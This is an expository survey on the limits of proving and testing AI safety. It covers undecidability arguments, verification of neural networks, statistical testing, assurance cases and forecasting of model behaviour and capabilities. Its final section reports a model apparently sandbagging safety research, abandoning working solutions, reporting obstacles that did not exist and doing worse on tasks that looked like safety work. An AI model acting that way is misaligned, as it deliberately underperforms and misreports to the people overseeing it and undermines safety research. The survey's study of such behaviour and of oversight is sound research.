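Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the most ambitious version. Its core has three premises:

1. A truly general AI must be able to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
2. Whether it is safe depends on what it does, not on how its code is written, and some programs are safe while others aren't.
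3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a property of this kind.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify such systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". This is true if it means that no single algorithm gives the right verdict on all of them. Certifying a particular system may still be possible, since Rice's theorem is compatible with a separate safety proof for every system anyone ever builds. He accepts that exhaustive search could in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe.

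His answer to the objection that real computers are finite has the same gap. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so there is no general method for showing that a system is safe on every possible finite machine. But people often prove a particular statement for all sizes at once. For example, a one-sentence proof shows that the tally-mark machine adds one to a row of 1s of any length.

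Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that for certain update rules, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. He infers that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will remain safe after the update. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update turns any program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" gives the correct result for every program.

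The inference does hold for some other update rules. For example, a safe program could store the number of any program $T_i$ and, at its next update, become one that misbehaves if $T_i$ ever stops. But engineers can choose a rule that requires every update to keep the same filter around the new program. If the filter blocks a forbidden action, that action never happens, however much the rest changes. This sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, but the loss may be small.

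He also argues that an AI supervising another AI must be at least as expressive as the one it supervises, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on forever. However, a supervisor can require proofs, and a proof checker is far simpler than the systems that write the proofs.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that no general guarantee covers a complex AI system under open-ended conditions of use, but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions. This qualified claim is weaker than the title suggests and is hard to dispute.

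Three thousand random tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a known source. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) therefore can't be right for every kind of error when it claims that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to systems that are allowed a small rate of error. The claim is more plausible if the safety requirement concerns the worst possible input.

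### Choosing which programs to admit

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule forbids a certain action, which he calls opening the safe. As with halting, running a program can confirm a violation but can't in general rule one out. He proves that no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and open the safe if it finds one, so the gatekeeper could clear it only by proving the conjecture. The rule "answer every request eventually" is even harder to enforce, because in general finite evidence can establish neither compliance nor violation.

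A gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program, though. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and no forbidden ones. It can turn away the safe programs that aren't on the list, and their authors can rewrite them. Pérez-Acle points out that several mechanisms already in use avoid the impossibility result by giving something up:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it gives up |
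|---|---|---|
| Verifier for eBPF programs, which extend an operating system's kernel | Admits only programs it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Stops a transaction that exceeds its computing budget | Long computations |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it | Running the program unaltered |
| Proof-carrying code | Requires the author to supply a proof, then checks it | Safe programs that come without a proof |

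Verification methods that are allowed to abstain can leave few programs undecided. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and such methods classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe, with no mistakes. He then generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one he could identify by any method.

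Programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper are much harder to judge. Like Ismael's box with two lights, such a program runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the one that simulated its own adversary for the full time limit judged it correctly. He uses the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to prove that a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the time limit. A gatekeeper that may answer "don't know" need not run that long, because it can refuse the adversary without rejecting a program anyone needs.

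*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that safety should come from how engineers build a system, not from inspecting an arbitrary one afterwards. If the basic parts have a property and the ways of combining them preserve it, everything built from them has it too. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so any finite stack of layers finishes. The paper also suggests putting a "judge" program after the model to replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then meets the judge's criteria by construction, as long as the model and the judge always finish.

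This makes writing the judge the difficult part. A judge that examines one output at a time could also approve a hundred steps that look harmless individually but together do damage. Melo and colleagues warn that a guarantee about a language model's individual outputs doesn't extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop.

The judge also shows that an unpredictable part needn't make the whole system unpredictable. Conversely, Bulin (2025) proves in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* that if a system computes something no algorithm can, and all its parts but one are computable, then the remaining part is uncomputable.

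### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Verifiers that may decline to answer have a limit of their own. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties of an AI system:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* by some group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
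- It is *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three for the task of deciding whether a program always stops. In the simplest case the system, $A$, always finishes and makes no random choices. Consider this program:

```
run A on this program's own code
if A outputs "always stops": loop forever
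otherwise: stop
```

If $A$ outputs "always stops", the program loops forever and $A$ is wrong. An accurate $A$ therefore never gives that output, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can learn from this proof that the program stops, but $A$ can never output that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that make random choices and to many other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a state labelled harmful.

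Giving up the human-level requirement would do the least harm. The verifier would then give no answer for some programs built around the verifier itself, but every practical verifier already fails to give an answer far more often than that.

If people did not trust the system, it might still be accurate, but nobody could complete the proof above, because that proof assumes that $A$ is accurate. People could use the system by asking it for proofs and running them through a checker. The system and its checker would together form a trusted verifier, which has blind spots of its own.

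Giving up accuracy means accepting some wrong answers, as people do from human experts. Having the system give probabilities instead doesn't avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and only give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth. They show that for every such system, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always declines to answer.

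The theorem is correct, but its definition of "human-level" is so strict that one contrived failure disqualifies a system. The comparison is also uneven, because the person starts from the assumption that $A$ is accurate and $A$ does not. The person has proved only that the program stops if $A$ is accurate, and $A$ could output the same conditional statement if it could write sentences.

### How hard it is to check a network

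A network with a fixed number of inputs, each stored in a fixed number of bits, is a finite object, so questions about it are decidable. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed, though sometimes this is tiny. For example, if each input to the small network that turned (1, 2) into 3 could be off by up to 0.1, the unit that computes $0.5x + y - 1$ must be between 1.35 and 1.65. The unit that computes $-x + 0.25y$ must be between −0.625 and −0.375, so the network always replaces it with 0. The output is twice the first unit plus three times the second, so it is between 2.7 and 3.3. This arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

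This was easy because neither unit could switch between positive and negative. When a unit can switch, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, and at worst each such unit doubles the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 units each, so there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases.

Units that replace negative numbers with 0 are called ReLUs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. The problem is in NP because such an input is a certificate that anyone can check by running the network once. It is as hard as anything in NP because networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The condition "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" fails only if $x = y = 0$ and $z = 1$, and the unit

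$$\max(0,\; z - x - y)$$

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network with one such unit for each condition can output 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. With some extra units to exclude fractional inputs, a fast verifier for every ReLU network would quickly solve every puzzle of this type.

The problem is even harder for some transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. They show that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. This means that both problems are as hard as any that a computer can solve with an exponential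 amount of memory.

The shortest text that a small transformer accepts can be enormously long. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can check that a text counts correctly from 0 to $2^{2^N}$. For $N = 10$ that is about $10^{308}$, so the shortest accepted text could be too long to write down anywhere. This matters less for real language models, which take input only up to a certain length. If the limit is a million words, any text that the model accepts is short enough to serve as proof that it accepts something, though finding such a text can still be very hard.

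These results concern the hardest networks of each size, and engineers can avoid those or train networks to be easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on real examples. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A minimal tool built as a baseline settled 46%.

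The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but the competition provides much more evidence about small ones. Nearly a third of the problems involved networks with about 4,000 weights, and only 18 involved the largest. Most of the properties were also narrow. A typical one is that an image classifier keeps the same label when every pixel changes slightly.

One set of problems came from six image classifiers trained so that such proofs would be possible. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the full range of brightness, one of these networks labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was stable for 66.0%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Even if every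 timeout for the first network had ended in a proof, its 66.0% would have risen only to 72.6%, because a small change does alter the label for most of the correctly labelled pictures that lacked a proof.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

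None of the verification problems involved a property like "this language model never helps anyone build a weapon". A faster verifier wouldn't help prove such a property, because nobody knows how to write it as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

### What testing can show

Where proof isn't available, people test. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way can still have a failure rate, because the inputs it will meet are uncertain. The rule that $n$ random successes put the failure rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, has a counterpart for time. If failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is 5% when

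$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}.$$

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and a single failure would increase the required testing time by more than half.

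In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't measure failure rates as low as life-critical software requires. They also considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in 1,000 hours and the failures were independent, three versions would rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish independence either, because that would require measuring how often the versions fail together, and that rate is too low to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against assuming independence in 1986, when they tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

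Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a record of success should lead someone to believe. Suppose a person starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values of $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

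A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion hours. Someone can be more confident only if they had good reasons before the test began, such as a proof or a very simple design.

All these calculations assume that use resembles the tests. Suppose a driving system passes 30 million random tests, which puts its failure rate below one in ten million. If only one test in 10,000 took place at night, the 3,000 night tests show only that the failure rate at night is below one in 1,000. For a customer who does half their driving at night, the bound is about one in 2,000, which is 5,000 times weaker than the original bound.

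Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% on a benchmark is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This is right when someone can seek out those cases, but the score may be all a user needs when failures are random and do little harm.

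Gumbau Mezquita proves that a changing system can pass every test at every stage and still be unsafe. At stage $t$, his testers try the inputs 0 to $t$, and the program behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This proof is a good argument against tests that developers, or the system itself, can foresee. Testers could expose the program by trying one large number chosen at random, but they would probably miss a program that misbehaved on only a handful of inputs. Rare failures still matter because, as Großmann points out, even a tiny failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. For example, a service that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in ten million would fail 100 times a day.

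### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices usually combine several kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. The case includes evidence for each step and lists the assumptions.

Consider a hospital pump in which a neural network decides how fast to give a painkiller. The claim is that the chance of an overdose in any hour is below one in a billion. Nobody could show this by testing the pump as a whole, and proving it about the network would be difficult. So the designers add a limiter, a short program that cuts any rate above a fixed maximum down to that maximum. The case might then have four parts:

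- **Restricted design.** The motor receives instructions only from the limiter, never directly from the network.
- **Proof.** For every possible output of the network, the limiter's output is at or below the maximum.
- **Testing.** Trials measure how often the network asks for too much and how often the limiter's hardware fails.
- **Monitoring.** A separate sensor stops the pump and calls a nurse if the patient's breathing slows.

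Suppose that in any hour the network has a one-in-1,000 chance of requesting too much, and the limiter's hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If these events are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion. Supporting the first figure takes 3,000 hours of testing, and the second takes three million, which 342 pumps can complete in a year. This is practical, unlike the 340,000 years of testing needed to support the one-in-a-billion figure directly.

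As in ARC's example of three rare conditions, the saving depends on independence, in this case between failures of the network and failures of the limiter. A power surge could break that independence by making both fail at once. Testing can't establish independence, so the designers need a physical reason to expect it, such as separate chips and power supplies. They also need the maximum to be right for the patient. If someone enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the patient can get an overdose even when every part works correctly.

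The limiter doesn't prevent the pump from giving too little. Finite evidence can't settle a requirement like "relieve the pain eventually", so the designers might replace it with a deadline that a test can check, such as an alarm if the pump delivers nothing for ten minutes.

A formal guarantee may need testing to find out how often it applies. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes 22 types of formal certificate for systems built on language models. One type concerns how much edits to a text change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside a system. The proof is sound but depends on a premise, which held in trials for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble. Someone who knew only that a proof existed would expect it to cover those queries too, though it usually does not.

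### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed relying mainly on proof to argue that advanced AI is safe. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

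The best argument for formal proof is that it covers the rare and hostile inputs that testing handles worst. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI that writes the proof, and a gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without one. Proofs have also become much easier to write now that AI systems produce millions of lines of Lean.

Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that assuming an accurate model is a lot to ask in an open, changing environment. Supporters can reply that a model needn't be accurate if it is pessimistic. A warehouse robot doesn't have to predict where people will walk if it assumes they could step in any direction at any moment and always leaves itself room to brake, though this makes it slower.

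A pessimistic model works less well when the harm depends on what people do with information. For a chemistry assistant, it would have to assume that any user might be a poisoner, and the assistant could then explain very little chemistry. As of late 2026, verifiers are improving quickly. The other two parts of the proposal, specifications and world models, are good enough for some narrow machines, such as the pump and the robot. Nobody has adequate ones for a general-purpose assistant, and making proofs easier to produce won't provide them.

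## Forecasting what AI systems will do and become able to do

Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose assistant, but its developers and users still have to guess what it will do. They may want to know whether it will get a particular task right, how often it will misbehave over a billion conversations, or what its successor will be able to do. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so even the simplest of these forecasts raises the question of whether the answer is determined at all.

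### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each piece of text at random. Users can often make it always take the most probable piece instead, a setting called greedy decoding. The answers should then be identical, but on most services they still vary.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

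A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to make full use of its chips. When the batch size changes, the software may split up its sums differently, which changes the last digits of the results. This affects the model's choice of word only when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the model writes "eggs" with one order of addition and "butter" with another. Everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice, so the two answers can be very different.

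In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt mainly because the batch size changes with the number of people using the service. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose parallel parts may finish in a different order each time, but the company said the calculation hardly ever adds numbers in whatever order they arrive (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, which also links to the company's code for fixing the problem; Willison 2025). The code keeps each request's sums in the same order whatever the batch size. Before the fix, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. Afterwards they all matched, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), which puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

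Storing more digits also makes outputs more reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially in BF16, a format that keeps two or three decimal digits, and hardly at all in FP32, which keeps about seven. Switching between formats can still change the answer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that takes little compute and brings the outputs closer together, but doesn't guarantee that they will match.

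A deployed model's answer is determined by its starting point if that includes the random numbers, the hardware, the number format and the other requests in the batch. The user can't see most of these, but the operator could fix or record them. The obstacle is therefore missing information and engineering, not a limit in principle. Repeatable answers could still be hard to predict, as the distant cells of the cellular automaton rule 30 are.

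### Whether a model will succeed at a task

The surest way to predict a model's answer to a known prompt is to run the model on it first. People need other methods when deciding whether to give a model a task that nobody has tried yet or whose result they couldn't easily check.

Unaided people are not very good at predicting what AI systems will do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong. Lexin Zhou and colleagues found in the same year that models failed more often on tasks people consider hard, but that the models they tested made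 some mistakes even on the easiest tasks.

Trained predictors do better. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates were well calibrated on familiar kinds of question and less so on new ones. In 2025 another group that included Zhou rated questions on 18 scales of demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and measured how each model's success fell as the demands rose. A predictor built on these ratings was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time.

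For longer tasks, the kind of work helps a good deal in predicting whether an AI agent will succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. Someone who forecast each task using only these rates would have an expected Brier score of 0.33 for monitoring but 0.46 for launching, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 from giving every task a 50% chance.

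Better records of past tasks would improve forecasts of a model's success, but only to a limit. If a model succeeds on half its attempts at exactly the same task, 50% is the best possible forecast for any one attempt, unless the forecaster also has the random numbers used to sample the model's output.

### Rare behaviour at the scale of deployment

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000, but a deployed model may answer billions of prompts a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given behaviour, rather than recording only whether the model misbehaved. A prompt that the model almost always refuses might still produce the behaviour one time in a million. The highest elicitation probability in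 a set of prompts usually rises as the set grows, and they found that this rise is fairly regular.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For large $n$ they assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = K n^{-c},$$

where $K$ and $c$ are positive constants, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in a million and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts has then cut the logarithm by a third, and the forecast is that each further factor of ten will do the same:

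| One prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Source | measured | measured | forecast | forecast |

Researchers tested a forecasting method on prompts asking Claude models how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the prompt-set sizes and models they tried, it was within that range 72% of the time, and the errors averaged 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been much larger. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

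Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked for a key word, such as an ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

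A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about $1 - e^{-5}$, or more than 99%.

This is one of the most useful results on forecasting language models, but Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and only with test and deployment prompts from the same source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's more recent method of simulating a deployment also loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. More computing would help with both, but it wouldn't help much against attackers who change their prompts after seeing how the model responds, or with Hilton's imagined model that changes its behaviour in 2032, since today's prompts might show no rising tail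 to extrapolate.

### From training loss to abilities

Nobody can run a model that doesn't exist yet. Training it is the equivalent of simulation, and for the largest models this costs a fortune, so forecasting its abilities beforehand requires a shortcut. There is a good one for the *training loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

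$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of pieces of text in the training data. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is about 1.94. Doubling both lowers it to 1.89. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

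Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.89 what the model can do. OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a reasoning task where performance had been falling as models got larger. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results for particular tasks and found that performance closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases.

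All-or-nothing scoring is part of the reason AI abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. This looks like a sudden jump to someone who measures only whole tasks, but they could have predicted it by measuring the steps, so surprises of this kind come from poor measurement. It is less clear what anyone could measure to predict that a model will find an entirely new way of doing a task.

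### The time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids forecasting task by task. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The *time horizon*, $h$, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 96% of one-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take six and three-quarter hours.

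Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) put the longest horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth stayed roughly exponential but sped up. Someone who had extended the seven-month trend for those 20 months would have forecast a horizon of six hours.

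No theory explains why the horizon should double at regular intervals, so nobody can be sure that it will keep doing so.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. The doubling time would change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

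Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how noisy individual measurements are. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. Extrapolating from 27 hours in November at METR's latest rate gives about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her original range. Her original forecast therefore currently looks better than the revised one, though this isn't a clean test because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the figure covers only public models.

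Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how well the chart describes real work. He argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart suggest. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With $\beta = 1$ and typical lengths of three and six hours, these figures imply a horizon of a little under an hour in March and about three hours in October. That is about a ninth of METR's figure for public models, but it doubled roughly every four months, nearly as fast as METR's. So Naam is right about the level, but whether he is right about the growth depends on the success rate one cares about, because agents can get better at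 long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

Progress is harder to see in tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasts based on the trend are therefore safest for work that a computer can mark.

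The rate of improvement may also depend on the models themselves. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the uncertainty range as 1.5 to 2.8 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This makes long-range forecasts harder, and better measurement of today's models can't entirely fix the problem, since the future rate depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

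### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of forecasts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and no leading model scored above 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, capped at 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so halving its actions would quadruple its score.

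GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the test, and three months later, in July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto remarked that if you extend the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would saturate the test by the end of the year. He gave no probability, and his tone suggests he wasn't sure how seriously to take the extrapolation.

The answer depends heavily on which line one extends. These are three ways to project the same two scores four months ahead, to November:

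| What keeps growing at the same rate | Forecast for November |
|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 18% |
| Odds of success, $p/(1-p)$ | 82% |
| The score itself, by the same factor | 100%, reached by October |

OpenAI reported 99% for GPT-6 Astra in September, in *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The line based on odds came closest to the standard result, but it is easy to choose the right scale afterwards, and two points are very little evidence. Forecasters also have to specify which setup they mean. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-built setup and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

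Forecasters who did give numbers were mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: three-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
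| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median AI researcher: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of these forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about capabilities.

The misses are related, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence that people are bad at forecasting. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and a forecaster who guessed that it wouldn't would underestimate progress on nearly every question. Todd often assumed a rate between the old and new ones. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although on a steady exponential it is as large a step as 10% to 20%. He could have avoided this second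 mistake with the data available at the time.

### Behaviour that developers did not foresee

Someone has to think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

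OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so extrapolating from it would have wrongly predicted no gap for Astra.

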